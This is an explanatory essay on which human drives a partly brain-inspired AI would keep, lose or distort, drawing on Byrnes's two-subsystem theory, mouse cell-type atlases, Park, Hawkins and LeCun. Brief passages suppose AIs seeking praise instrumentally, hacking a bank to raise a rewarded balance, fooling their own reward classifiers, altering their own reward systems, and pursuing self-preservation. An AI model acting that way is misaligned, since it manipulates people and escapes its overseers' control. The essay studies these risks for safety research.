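# Which Human Drives a Partly Brain-Inspired AI Would Inherit, Lose or Distort

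## What a partly brain-inspired AI is and where drives come from

A partly brain-inspired AI copies some of the brain's algorithms or structures without reproducing any particular brain. For example, its designers might copy the rules by which the brain learns and write the rest themselves. Human beings are curious, fear death, love their children and care what other people think, and all of these drives depend on mechanisms in the brain. An AI that copies only part of the brain may or may not include the mechanisms behind any given drive.

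### Between a copied brain and a clean start

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, compares three routes to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine at least as smart as humans in most or all respects. On the "de novo" route, programmers devise the algorithms themselves. In whole brain emulation, technicians scan one particular person's brain, turn the scan into a model and run the model on a computer. A partly brain-inspired AI comes from the route between these two, which Eth calls neuromorphic AGI, where researchers study the human brain and borrow certain key features of its architecture.

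The edges are blurry. A simulation of a generic human brain, rather than a particular person's, would fall somewhere between the middle route and emulation. At the other edge, according to an essay in Asterisk, DeepMind's 2013 Atari-playing program drew on hippocampal replay (the brain's rehearsal of past experience) and dopamine-based learning, whereas the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, takes little from the brain. Using a brain-like chip does not determine the design of the mind that runs on it. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025) describes a language model on such a chip, and *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (2026) describes a chip that runs both brain-style spiking networks and ordinary deep networks.

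One advantage of emulation is that it can reproduce human motivation without anyone understanding it. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model an emulation only if it matches the original's outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biophysical detail. A faithful emulation of a vain man would be vain for the same reasons he is, even if no scientist could identify the circuit responsible. A partly brain-inspired AI would not inherit drives automatically in this way. Eth observes that its builders need less detail than emulators do, but more conceptual understanding. They will probably leave out what they do not understand.

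Brain-like AI may well arrive before whole brain emulation. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the most advanced simulation of a whole organism as of 2026 is BAAIWorm, a roundworm model that reproduces basic movement but cannot learn. The same memo quotes an optimistic estimate of the late 2040s for the first human emulation, from Max Schons, who co-wrote a report on brain emulation, with a warning that it could take 20 to 50 years longer. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, argued in his Foresight Institute talk *Challenges for Safe and Beneficial Brain Like AGI* that brain-like AGI could plausibly arrive within decades and long before emulation.

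That order of arrival would worry the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thinks the middle route is the most dangerous of the three. As Eth reports the argument, a partly brain-inspired AI would be messier than one designed from the ground up, and so harder to align with any chosen values, and it would lack the safeguards, such as compassion, that an emulation would carry over from the person scanned. Eth agrees and plots expected safety against similarity to a human brain as a J-shaped curve. Safety falls as designs get messier, then rises once they are close enough to a brain to contain human values. The curve is not based on data. It also assumes that human values appear together near the end of the scale, but compassion, curiosity and the wish for status might each depend on different parts of the brain, in which case an AI could have some without the others.

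### Reinforcement learning and reward

Reinforcement learning is a method of training by trial and error. The system, or agent, takes an action, receives a number that scores the action, and adjusts itself so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The rule that produces the number is the reward function. In the notation of Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the agent looks for a policy π (a rule for choosing actions) that makes this quantity as large as possible:

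V_π(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ]

Here s is the state at each step, a is the action, R is the reward for taking that action in that state, and E is the average over possible outcomes. Because the agent maximises total reward, it can accept a low reward now to get higher ones later. The formula doesn't restrict what R rewards. The same learning algorithm can learn chess if it is rewarded for checkmate, or Go if it is rewarded for winning at Go.

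Murphy's agent computes its rewards internally, from what it observes. Animals must do something similar, since food carries no reward signal of its own and some circuit has to react to it as good. Byrnes (2026), in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, holds that the human brain runs a form of model-based reinforcement learning, in which the learner builds a model of the world and plans with it. On this view, the brain's reward function is the collection of our many innate drives, such as that pain is bad and eating when hungry is good. The code of a brain-like AGI will also have a place for a reward function, and its programmers can put whatever they like there.

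### The learning subsystem and the steering subsystem

To locate the brain's reward function, Byrnes, in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised 2026), first distinguishes parts of the brain that learn from scratch from parts that do not. A part learns from scratch if its early outputs help the animal no more than chance would, and become useful only through learning within that animal's lifetime. The same is true of a neural network with random starting weights or a blank flash drive.

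He claims this of three large structures:

- the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, in a broad sense that takes in the hippocampus and part of the amygdala;
- the striatum beneath it, again broadly, with the nucleus accumbens and another part of the amygdala;
- the cerebellum, at the back of the skull.

Together they form the learning subsystem. The rest is the steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem (the stalk that joins the brain to the spinal cord), which is active and useful from birth. Byrnes estimates that the learning subsystem takes up more than 90% of the human brain's volume. This estimate is rough, because he puts the cortex and striatum at about 80% and the cerebellum at about 10%, which add up to only about 90%, and in the Foresight Institute talk he had said about 96%.

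In Byrnes's account, the learning subsystem has no innate content but plenty of innate structure, including its learning rules, its large-scale wiring and settings such as how fast each region learns. Learning from scratch therefore differs from the old idea of the blank slate. The steering subsystem can also change with experience, but only in narrow ways that fall far short of what learning French requires. Byrnes cites a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that in effect keeps a tally of fights won and makes a frequent winner more aggressive.

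The steering subsystem's most important job here is to supply reward. Suppose a squirrel and a human infant have learning subsystems that run much the same algorithm. The squirrel's steering subsystem directs its attention to acorns and rewards it for dealing with them. Behaviour that tends to precede reward becomes more frequent, and the squirrel gradually builds a model of the world full of nuts, soil and hiding places. The infant's steering subsystem directs attention to faces and voices and rewards social contact, so the same algorithm builds a model full of people and in time produces conversation and tact. This is why, in the words of the Asterisk essay, "humans learn social deception and squirrels learn to bury nuts". This account is simplified, because the steering subsystem can also produce behaviour without any learning. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that detects an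 approaching bird and connects directly to a circuit for running away.

A reward for surviving or reproducing would come far too late and too rarely to teach an animal anything, so natural selection produced rewards for intermediate things such as food, warmth, play and exploration. Some of these rewards need elaborate computation. According to the Asterisk essay, dopamine neurons in young songbirds respond to whether a sung note comes closer to the bird's memory of its tutor's song, and the same circuits suppress the error signal when the bird sings to a mate. This is good evidence that a brain can compute reward from learned material and social context, at least for one skill in one kind of animal.

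The division itself is more contested. Byrnes points to newborns, whose movements some developmental scientists attribute almost entirely to the brainstem, but he admits that this evidence can mislead, because a three-month-old has already had about four million waking seconds in which to learn. The brain's wiring seems to offer a better argument, at least for the cerebellum.

The cerebellum has about 50 billion tiny granule cells, and a genome of less than a gigabyte could hardly specify every connection to them. If the fine wiring is random, the cells downstream can use it only by learning. Many, but not all, areas of the cortex have similar cells.

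Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker disagree, holding that the cortex contains innate modules. Researchers who describe the cortex as a network that evolution has already trained also disagree. Byrnes says that his confidence comes mostly from how many facts he has been able to explain by assuming he is right. That is a reasonable basis for him to continue his work, but a weaker reason for anyone else to accept the theory. The Asterisk essay, though sympathetic, calls the theory "far from validated in its details", although counts of cell types in the mouse brain fit it.

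If Byrnes is right, engineers could copy the whole learning subsystem without copying any drives, and every drive would have to come from whatever they put in place of the hypothalamus and brainstem. If the cortex has innate modules, engineers who copy it might also copy some human motivation, or might lose that motivation because they copied the cortex's learning rule and not its modules.

Byrnes offers several reasons to think that even lofty motives start in the steering subsystem. Researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that orchestrate parenting and sociability, just as others orchestrate aggression. He also cites Hume's law, the contested principle that facts alone never imply what anyone ought to do. Finally, he notes that if the reward function of MuZero, a program that learns by reinforcement, always returned zero, the program would produce random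 outputs forever and never pursue justice. The rodent findings are the strongest of these reasons, though they show only that the hypothalamus contributes to social motives, not that it is their only source. The MuZero argument is sound for a system that learns from reward alone, but it does not cover one that learns by imitation.

### Three reasons an AI might seek praise

Suppose an AI fishes for compliments. It asks whether its answer was helpful, mentions its past successes and steers conversations toward people who admire it. This behavior could have at least three quite different explanations.

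The AI might have an innate drive for praise, meaning one built into its reward function rather than learned. The reward function would contain a term that goes up when people express approval, making praise attractive in itself.

Or the AI might have a learned goal, acquired from experience or training data. If it trained on the writings of people who wanted praise, it may act as they did, even if nothing in its design rewards praise. Byrnes attributes the abilities of language models overwhelmingly to this kind of imitation, and stresses that it is very different from how people imitate one another. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It could reproduce the diarist's style and opinions convincingly without containing the causal structure of the brain that produced them. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it would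 probably make one up. Similarly, a model trained on a vain person's diary would write vainly, but it might not have the drive behind the diarist's vanity.

Finally, praise might be an instrumental goal, one the AI pursues only because it helps achieve another goal. Admirers provide money, computing power and second chances. An AI that wanted only to design better solar cells could work this out and start seeking praise.

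This last possibility is one case of instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different ultimate goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as gathering resources, staying in operation and keeping options open. Byrnes traces it to "consequentialist preferences", his term for preferences about the future state of the world, especially weeks or months ahead. Future options take time to become useful, so an agent that cares only about the form of its next sentence has little use for allies. Convergence is therefore not inevitable, but Byrnes doubts that developers can avoid it by building AIs with no consequentialist preferences, because such an AI would accomplish little and a less cautious company would soon outdo it. He points out that people have both consequentialist preferences and other kinds.

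The behaviour can look identical in all three cases until circumstances change. If the AI knows that its judge has no power and will forget the conversation, an AI that wants praise as a means to other goals should stop seeking it, while one with an innate drive should continue. An AI that imitates people is harder to predict. It will probably continue where the situation resembles its training data, and may do something arbitrary where it does not. A developer who dislikes the behaviour would have to change the reward function if the drive is innate, the training data if the AI is imitating, and either the AI's ultimate goals or the payoff from flattery if praise is a means to an end. Real systems could easily combine all three, as people presumably do.

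### Kept, dropped and distorted

A design keeps a drive when it includes the mechanism behind it and that mechanism responds to roughly the same things as in people. For example, an AI with a built-in reward for praise would keep the human drive fairly well if it worked among a few colleagues whose opinion of it depended on how it behaved. A drive is lost when engineers leave out its mechanism because they think it unnecessary, dislike it or never work out how to build it. Some drives may be necessary for general intelligence, so engineers may not be able to leave out every drive they would like to.

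A drive is distorted when its mechanism survives but different things trigger it, because the AI lacks a body, a childhood or a fixed number of copies. For example, humans sense approval largely through faces and tones of voice, while an AI might only have a button that users click. Byrnes thinks programmers could supply a virtual body, and even virtual hormones, if intelligence turned out to require them, so the lack of a body is partly the programmers' choice. Childhood may be harder to replace. A child learns whose praise counts over years of depending on a few adults, whereas an AI might be rated by a million strangers in its first week.

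Copying has no human precedent, and it could distort a drive without breaking the mechanism behind it. An AI that finds praise rewarding could make a thousand copies of itself and have them praise it. If engineers built the mouse's tally of won fights into software, every new copy would inherit the confidence that comes from winning without having fought.

An AI can lose a human drive and still show the behaviour associated with it, through imitation or instrumental reasoning. For example, an AI with no reward for praise has lost the drive for praise, but it may still fish for compliments because it learned from human writing or because it depends on its customers' goodwill.

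## Which human drives such an AI needs and which can be left out

Engineers who copied the learning subsystem would still have to decide what to reward it for. In *Two subsystems* (revised January 2026), Byrnes sorts the possible drives into three groups: those a mind needs to become generally intelligent, other human drives, and drives that no animal has but a programmer might invent.

| Group | Byrnes's examples | Do people have them? | Would an AGI have them? |
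|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for general intelligence | Curiosity; attention to people, language and technology | Yes | Yes |
| Other human drives | Social instincts, disgust, awe, hunger, pain, fear of spiders | Often, but not always | Only if researchers learn how they work and persuade developers to add them |
| Invented drives | Raising a company's bank balance; inventing a better solar cell; doing what a supervisor wants | No | Yes, by default |

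### Byrnes's reasons

Byrnes thinks an AGI needs curiosity mainly at the start. A system that knows nothing about the world can't work out that exploring it would be useful, so something has to reward exploration directly. Later, the programmers could probably turn that reward off. An experienced AGI trying to invent a better solar cell would still look for new information as a means to that goal, because new information had helped it before.

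A system driven only by curiosity could spend forever finding patterns in the shapes of clouds and ignore people completely. Byrnes therefore expects an AGI to need something like the human infant's built-in attention to faces and voices. This should be easy to build, because a program that roughly distinguishes speech from other sounds would be enough. He also suspects that the steering subsystem sends signals that help set up the learning subsystem's architecture, but he leaves the details vague. He says he doesn't really know what else belongs in this group.

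Most of what people would call human nature falls into the second group, the drives that can be left out. It includes sympathy, love, guilt, jealousy and the sense of fairness. Byrnes puts these social instincts in this group because he thinks people can be highly intelligent without the usual ones. He also thinks the desire to behave ethically depends on them. If someone tells you that you ought to put pebbles in your ears, you will ask why, and no answer will persuade you unless it eventually appeals to something you already care about. In his view, an agent with no innate drives of this kind might still act ethically to win allies, but only while it needed them.

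Programmers will invent drives because it is the obvious thing to do. Anyone who wants an AI to increase a bank balance will write a reward function that contains the bank balance. Byrnes says this would work until the AI became competent enough to borrow money or hack into the bank's website. He thinks some invented drives could be very good for safety, but nobody yet knows how to write one that would reliably keep an AGI under control. For example, nobody knows how to write a drive to do what a supervisor wants.

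From this he concludes that a brain-like AGI will, by default, be capable but have radically nonhuman motives. Researchers want impressive results, and the quickest way to get them is to copy the learning subsystem, add the few drives it can't work without and reward it for the task at hand. None of this requires giving the AI sympathy, and researchers don't know how the brain produces it (the next section covers why it is hard to copy), so they will probably leave it until later.

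This forecast depends on what developers choose as well as on how brains work, and developers may want humanlike machines. *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually*, an essay from about 2025, predicts that many developers will deliberately make their AI agents more human, partly because customers like an assistant that is also something of a companion. But an assistant can have a warm manner without any built-in reward for other people's happiness. The essay holds that the innate mechanisms behind human kindness are weaker or absent in every AI system yet built.

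### People with unusual social instincts

Byrnes's evidence that an AI doesn't need social instincts comes from people whose instincts differ from the norm. He has known a couple of high-functioning sociopaths well, and reports that they understood language, science and themselves, and could carry out elaborate plans. An AI that could do everything they can would certainly count as AGI. He also cites autistic people, people with schizophrenia and a patient known as SM, who has no amygdala (a small, deep brain structure important for fear) and more or less lacks negative social emotions.

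Sociopaths show that someone can understand ethics without caring about it. Byrnes says they can correctly answer questions about what is honourable without being moved by the answers. He cites Jon Ronson's book *The Psychopath Test*, which describes attempts to teach empathy to psychopaths. One teacher concluded that the class had become "a finishing school for them", as the students had only got better at faking empathy.

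But Byrnes concedes that sociopaths have some social instincts, since they are more interested in manipulating people than in manipulating toys. He also doubts that their brains contain different circuits from everyone else's. He thinks the same drives are set to very different strengths, sometimes so weak that they are effectively absent. His cases therefore show that general intelligence can survive large changes in particular drives, but not that it would survive the loss of all of them together.

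The case of SM is weaker evidence than it looks. Byrnes himself places the amygdala in the learning subsystem, so SM lost part of that subsystem, and her steering subsystem may be working normally. She also seems to have had an amygdala as a young child, before a rare genetic disease destroyed it, so her case doesn't show whether an infant needs one. The evidence from autism is also inconclusive, because autistic people vary widely, and many want friends and care a great deal about others. Byrnes also guesses that people with typical social instincts are slightly underrepresented among the most brilliant scientists, but he offers no data.

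All of these people were also raised by adults with ordinary social instincts, who fed them, talked to them and taught them. That help may have made up for whatever the children lacked. No one knows how intelligent a person would become without either social instincts or help from people who have them. But an AI could get much the same help, because its engineers could give it all the human language it needed even if it never sought anyone's company.

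Sociopaths are good evidence that an intelligent mind doesn't need sympathy or guilt anywhere near the usual strength, but none of Byrnes's cases is good evidence that a mind could develop without any interest in people.

### The case that social drives are needed

David Jilk, Seth Herd, Stephen Read and Randall O'Reilly argued in 2017 that basic drives toward social interaction may be essential to developing cognitive abilities. They were writing about AI that imitates the essential computations of human cognition, and they thought it appropriate, even crucial, to reason about such AI by analogy with people. They also hoped that the same drives could help make the AI friendly. If these drives are essential, developers couldn't leave them out, and the default AGI would be less alien than Byrnes expects.

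*Toward Human-Level Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by the computer scientist Deokgun Park, suggests how social drives could matter to intelligence. Park claims that the essence of human-level intelligence is the ability to learn from other people's experience through language. If you have never tried cola and someone tells you that it is a dark, sparkling drink that tasted good, you should become as willing to drink it as if you had tasted it yourself. To learn language, a child has to pay attention to the people who speak it.

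Park thinks engineers need to copy only the human instincts that help produce human-level intelligence. Park would combine a blank, cortex-like learning module with innate parts that engineers write separately. Reflexes such as sucking, grasping and crawling would go into an "artificial hypothalamus", which would stay fixed while the rest of the system learned. The AI would also have social instincts to recognise faces, make eye contact, follow another person's gaze and attend to caregivers. A circuit would make a positive tone of voice rewarding and a negative one unpleasant. Language instincts would make the AI babble and listen for voice-like sounds.

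He plans to test the design on a virtual baby in a simulated home, where a mother character feeds it and talks to it. If the baby hears that the red ball is hot and then avoids the ball as though the ball had burned it, the baby has learned from language in his sense. The 2021 paper reports no results for the instincts, only a small trial of the learning module as a language model, a task at which existing designs did better.

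Much of Park's list is compatible with Byrnes's account, since Byrnes also thinks an AGI may need to attend to faces and speech. They differ most clearly on the reward for a kind voice. Language models have learned fluent language without that reward, so it can't be necessary for every design. But they trained on far more language than any child hears. A brain-like AI that had to learn from as little experience as a child has might need more guidance.

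Even if Jilk and his colleagues are right, the drives needed for intelligence may not be the ones that make people kind. Nothing on Park's list rewards the AI when its caregiver is happy for reasons unrelated to the AI. An AI could find people fascinating, enjoy their approval and learn a lot from them without caring about their welfare. Similarly, Byrnes says sociopaths retain an interest in people.

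One of the 2017 paper's four authors, who also wrote *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually*, has since become less hopeful. This co-author still endorses much of the paper's logic but not its "rather optimistic conclusions", which were partly a compromise among the four. In a comment below the essay, the co-author gives two reasons for doubt. A humanlike AGI probably won't have human social instincts, because they are hard to reverse-engineer. Even people with those instincts behave well partly because of the society around them, which wouldn't constrain an AGI in the same way.

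Others would include more human drives even if intelligence doesn't require them. Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018), in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, suggest that human values may rest partly on reward systems that all mammals share: play, panic and grief, fear, rage, seeking, lust and care. An AI that began with some knowledge of these could learn human values from fewer examples, and so have fewer chances to make a dangerous mistake while learning. The idea is plausible but untested. Because the list includes rage and panic, designers would have to distinguish between giving an AI information about a drive and giving it the drive.

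*Develop Anthropomorphic AGI to Save Humanity from Itself* goes further and recommends a fully brainlike AGI, which people would raise in a caring home much like a child. In *Two Paths Forward*, part of the same series as *Two subsystems*, Byrnes considers installing human social instincts in an AGI but rejects the idea that a loving family alone would be enough. Park's observation about animals supports him. A cub raised like a human baby still won't learn to talk, because upbringing works only on a brain that is ready to respond to it.

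### Hawkins and the cortex without goals

Jeff Hawkins, an entrepreneur who studies the cortex to build intelligent machines, divides the brain much as Byrnes does but reaches a far more reassuring conclusion. In Byrnes's paraphrase, which he admits may be a bit mean, Hawkins's book *A Thousand Brains* argues that the cortex has no goals of its own and is no more dangerous than a map on a table. Greed, self-preservation and other troublesome drives come from the "old brain", roughly what Byrnes calls the steering subsystem. Hawkins wants to copy only the cortex, so he sees little reason to fear the result.

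He replies that nobody plans to build a cortex and stop there. A useful AGI has to do things, so it will need a steering part, and the complete system's safety depends on how engineers design that part. *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, a later chapter by Herd, Read and the two colleagues who wrote the 2017 paper with them, also assumes that any intelligent agent needs something equivalent to goals. An agent that acted and thought at random would be unlikely to learn much.

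Byrnes also finds a contradiction in the book. Hawkins writes that the neocortex's model of the world "by itself has no goals or values", but elsewhere he identifies "we" with that model and says we imagine a better future that the old brain could ruin. A model without values couldn't prefer one future to another. Byrnes traces all motives to the steering subsystem. He thinks Hawkins wrongly attributes the motives people are proud of, such as wanting to understand the universe, to the cortex, and only motives like hunger and lust to the old brain.

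Byrnes's reply is a convincing objection to Hawkins's conclusion about safety. But the two largely agree that an AI modeled only on the cortex would inherit no human drives. It might still try to preserve itself, but only as a means to another goal.

### LeCun's cost module

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a design meant to let machines learn as efficiently as humans and animals. It does include a steering part, a "cost module" that measures the agent's discomfort as a single number. The module has two parts, according to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*. The intrinsic cost measures immediate discomfort, such as when the agent is damaged or breaks a built-in rule, and training can't change it. The critic learns to predict future intrinsic cost.

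LeCun's (2022) slides for a talk that April show how the agent would use these costs. It considers a series of actions, uses its model of the world to predict the state s that would follow each one, and looks for the series that makes the total cost C as small as possible:

C(s₀) + C(s₁) + … + C(s_T)

This is much like maximising total reward, with the sign reversed. The agent carries out the first one or first few actions of the best series. It can also use the actions it chose as training examples for a faster policy, so it doesn't have to plan from scratch each time.

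The designers set the agent's innate drives by choosing its intrinsic cost. They could make wasting energy uncomfortable for the agent and leave out any wish to dominate others. In Byrnes's terms, they could use human drives, invented ones or a mixture. But if they decide to include a drive such as kindness, they still have to work out how to write it as a cost.

Even if an agent's drives were permanently fixed, its behaviour could still change. Herd and colleagues point out that an agent keeps learning and may come to interpret its goals differently. One that protects pets might decide that cows are pets too. They suggest that people are partly protected from this because things that lead to reward become rewarding in themselves. Someone who helps the poor for religious reasons may keep helping them after losing their faith. The same process lets people acquire goals that nobody planned,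 such as collecting stamps. Herd and colleagues conclude that copying the human motivation system looks easier and safer than writing fixed goals by hand, but they worry that an AI with humanlike motives might alter its own reward system, much as people take drugs.

Since 2022, work on LeCun's design has focused mainly on its model of the world, and its hard-wired drives seem to remain largely a proposal. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025), for example, learned from video to predict what would happen next, and robots used it to plan simple movements toward a goal that a person supplied as a picture. LeCun left Meta around the end of 2025 to start a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, to continue this research.

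## The argument that social instincts are the hardest part of the brain to copy

To write human kindness into LeCun's cost module, someone would first have to find out how the brain produces it. Byrnes's account of the brain suggests that this will be harder than copying the general ability to learn. The argument goes like this:

1. The learning subsystem repeats a few kinds of module many times. Engineers who understand one module can build as many copies of it as they like.
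2. The steering subsystem consists of many special-purpose circuits. Understanding the circuit for thirst doesn't help much with the circuit for parenting.
3. Human social instincts come from circuits in the steering subsystem.
4. An AI that copies only the general learning algorithm will therefore lack human social instincts, unless engineers work out those circuits separately.

Anyone who thinks people learn their social drives will reject the third step. Even if all four steps are right, they don't show that social instincts are harder to copy than other innate drives, such as hunger. Byrnes bases that claim on a further problem, which is how an inborn circuit can respond to ideas that a person learns only later.

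### Cell types in the mouse brain

The best evidence for the first two steps comes from counting types of neurons. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, compared regions of the mouse brain. In the learning regions, the number of neuron types rises more slowly than the number of neurons, and in the steering regions it rises faster. They describe both patterns as power laws, which have this form:

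T = c × N^k

Here N is the number of neurons in a region, T is the number of neuron types, and c and k are constants. The exponent k is below 1 for the learning regions and above 1 for the steering regions. If k were 0.5 for learning regions and 1.5 for steering regions (both values are invented for illustration), a region with 100 times as many neurons would have 10 times as many types if it were a learning region and 1,000 times as many if it were a steering region.

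The cell-type counts come from atlases of the whole mouse brain that several teams published in 2023. To make such an atlas, researchers measure which genes are active in each of millions of cells. Software then groups cells with similar gene activity into clusters, and each cluster counts as a cell type. Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues sampled nearly 4.4 million cell nuclei and found 4,998 clusters, 97% of them neuronal (*The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, 2023). The midbrain had the greatest diversity of cell types, followed by the hypothalamus and then the pons and medulla, which make up the lower brainstem. Chen and Macosko both worked on this atlas.

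Another team got similar results. Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023), in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, found 5,322 clusters, of which 5,205 were neurons. Their main groups of neurons were:

| Where the neurons are | Kind of neuron | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Cortex, in the broad sense | Excitatory | 517 |
| Cortex, striatum and nearby areas | Inhibitory | 1,051 |
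| Thalamus and habenula | Excitatory | 148 |
| Hypothalamus and extended amygdala | Both | 1,404 |
| Midbrain and hindbrain | Excitatory, serotonin and dopamine | 1,431 |
| Midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum | Inhibitory | 1,040 |

(Some clusters belong to two groups, so the numbers add up to more than 5,205.) The cortex, broadly defined, has 4 to 15 times the volume of the other major structures but fewer types than the hypothalamus, the midbrain or the hindbrain.

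Chen and Macosko attribute the difference to what each subsystem does. Whether a patch of cortex handles faces or music depends mostly on the signals it receives, so evolution could enlarge the cortex by adding more of the same cells. The steering subsystem is more like tax software, in which programmers have to write out every rule and exception. For example, swallowing requires dozens of muscles to contract in the right order, and its circuit has to monitor breathing so that food doesn't enter the airway. Swallowing is one of hundreds of innate behaviours, and most of what its circuit does would be useless for the others.

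The atlases give mixed evidence on how distinct the cell types in the hypothalamus and brainstem are. Chen and Macosko describe most of them as highly distinct, but Yao and colleagues found that types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain resemble one another more closely than types in the cortex do. *A Comprehensive Atlas of Cell Type Density Patterns* (2025) also reports a fairly uniform mix of cell types across the parts of the hypothalamus. If many steering types are small variations on a few basic types, engineers may have less to work out than the raw counts suggest. However, cells with similar gene activity can have different connections, and the types in these regions tend to occupy small areas, as we would expect if they belong to many local circuits.

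To support the third step, Chen and Macosko cite experiments in which stimulating particular cells in the rodent steering subsystem produced thirst, itch, nausea or the experience of social isolation. They also cite case studies of people who felt despair, shame or extreme generosity when doctors stimulated the midbrain or hypothalamus. Like the rodent findings on parenting, these cases show that the region contributes to social emotions, but the circuit that determines when a person feels shame could still be elsewhere.

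The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. It also isn't independent support for Byrnes's interpretation, because Chen and Macosko thank him for inspiring the subsystem concept and for helping during the writing. They also thank Adam Marblestone, whose Asterisk essay *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* endorses Byrnes's division of the brain. The cell counts don't depend on Byrnes's theory, and two separate teams found much the same pattern. But the claim that the pattern reflects a split between learning and steering comes from a small group of people who have influenced one another.

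### The symbol grounding problem

A child who is afraid of spiders will be frightened when she sees one, and also when her brother says there is one on her back. How could her genes produce the second reaction?

According to Byrnes, the child's cortex learns the concept of a spider from experience and stores it as a pattern of activity among neurons. Which neurons take part depends on what she happened to see and learn, so they will be different in her brother's brain. Her genes can't contain an instruction to connect the spider neurons to the fear circuit, because nothing distinguishes those neurons in advance.

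Learning can't solve the problem by itself either. A learning algorithm could discover which neurons should trigger fear, but only if it received a signal showing when fear was the right reaction. Something innate has to supply that signal. This is the symbol grounding problem, and Byrnes says it had stumped him since he first became interested in neuroscience in 2019. He proposes a solution in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), which works for spiders as follows:

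1. A crude detector in the brainstem responds to simple patterns of shape and movement, such as something small that skitters. It makes mistakes. A centipede may set it off, and an odd-looking venomous spider that keeps still may not.
2. The detector triggers an innate reaction. The child feels jittery, and her eyes and head turn toward the spider. Her attention also shifts, so that her cortex stops daydreaming and represents the spider instead.
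3. A learned predictor, probably in the amygdala or nearby, receives signals from the cortex and learns to predict the brainstem's reaction.
4. The predictor's output travels along an innate connection back to the steering subsystem, where it can trigger the same reaction even if the detector is silent.

The predictor learns from its errors:

error = s − p(c)

Here c is the pattern of activity in the cortex, p(c) is the predicted reaction, and s is the reaction the brainstem actually produces. If the child sees a spider and the predictor had predicted no reaction, the error is large, and the predictor adjusts to respond more strongly to similar patterns. Byrnes thinks the steering subsystem can also turn this learning off when she isn't paying attention to what she sees. Otherwise she might learn to fear whatever she was daydreaming about when the spider appeared.

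After a few encounters, the predictor responds to the word "spider", to webs and to the corner of the basement where she saw one. Her brother's warning now frightens her. Her genes had to specify the detector, the reaction and the predictor's wiring, but not which neurons would represent spiders.

Byrnes thinks the brain recognises people in a similar way. Innate detectors respond to faces, voices and the way people walk, and together they turn on a signal that means roughly "I am thinking of another person". A predictor learns when that signal comes on, so the signal can also come on when you think about an absent friend. He is very confident about this part, since nearly all animals treat members of their own species differently from everything else.

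But detecting that you are thinking about a person isn't enough for the steering subsystem to determine what that person feels, or whether the feeling is about you. Suppose you hear that a friend finds you boring. Your face detector has nothing to respond to, and no simple pattern of shapes or sounds means "finds you boring". Hunger is easier because the body can signal directly that it needs food. Byrnes proposes a way of reading other people's feelings as part of his suggested circuit for compassion, but he calls his specific examples of social instincts much more speculative than the detectors and predictors.

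The solution also depends on the learner's surroundings. Newly hatched geese usually follow their mother, but if she is absent during a few critical hours, they may attach themselves to a boot or a box. A human baby sees few convincing faces that don't belong to people. An AI with the same face detector might see thousands of cartoon characters and advertisements before it met a person, and its predictor would learn from all of them. Its social drives might then respond to the wrong things, even though it had the human mechanism.

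### Weaknesses in the argument

The number of cell types in the steering subsystem is a poor measure of how hard social instincts will be to copy. Many of those types may serve breathing, swallowing or body temperature, and an AI wouldn't need a circuit for swallowing. None of the atlases sorts its clusters by whether they contribute to social behaviour.

The number of cell types may have little to do with the number of instincts. Yao and colleagues found only 26 clusters whose cells came mostly from one sex, even though male and female mice differ in how they mate, fight and care for their young. Either those differences require few sex-specific cell types, or the same types can do different things in the two sexes. Either way, an engineer copying one social instinct might need to understand only a small part of the steering subsystem.

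Byrnes himself thinks the part of the brain that produces social instincts could be small. He hypothesizes that a single circuit produces compassion, spite and the desire to be liked, and that the desire to be liked leads people to seek status and follow norms. If he is right, the circuit is hard to discover, but a programmer who had a correct description of it might need only a few pages of code to build it. One research group could publish that description, and every AI company could use it. If instead each social instinct has its own circuit, developers might include only the two or three that scientists had worked out.

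Engineers also have tools that evolution lacked. A genome has to build a face detector out of neurons without any examples, but engineers can train a classifier (a program that sorts things into categories) on millions of labelled faces. Byrnes notes that innate detectors are much cruder than modern image classifiers. Engineers could even train one classifier to detect when the AI was thinking about a person, which would replace both the innate detector and the learned predictor. They could do the same for harder concepts, such as someone feeling hurt, if they could collect reliable examples.

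This makes the symbol grounding problem look much less serious for an AI than for a genome. But a classifier only recognises things. It doesn't settle, for example, whether another person's pain should be unpleasant for the AI, or whether that should depend on who the person is. Classifiers can also be fooled. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) shows a picture of a chihuahua that a standard image classifier confidently labels a microwave after a change too small for people to see. An AI that found happy faces rewarding would have a reason to look for images that fool its classifier in the same way, since these might be easier to produce than happy people. And if the AI kept learning, its representation of people might change until the classifier no longer worked.

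Whole brain emulation would avoid these problems, so social instincts are hard to copy only if the brain is copied selectively, though an emulation could still get them wrong. Chen and Macosko point out that most cell types in the steering subsystem are very rare, and that conventional counting methods can't detect the loss of 30% of a population of a few thousand neurons. An emulation that misrepresented such a population might be as intelligent as the original person but have different motives. In principle, engineers could also emulate only the hypothalamus and brainstem and connect them to an artificial learning system. They would then need to understand at least the connections between the two, including those that carry the predictors' outputs, in order to reproduce them.

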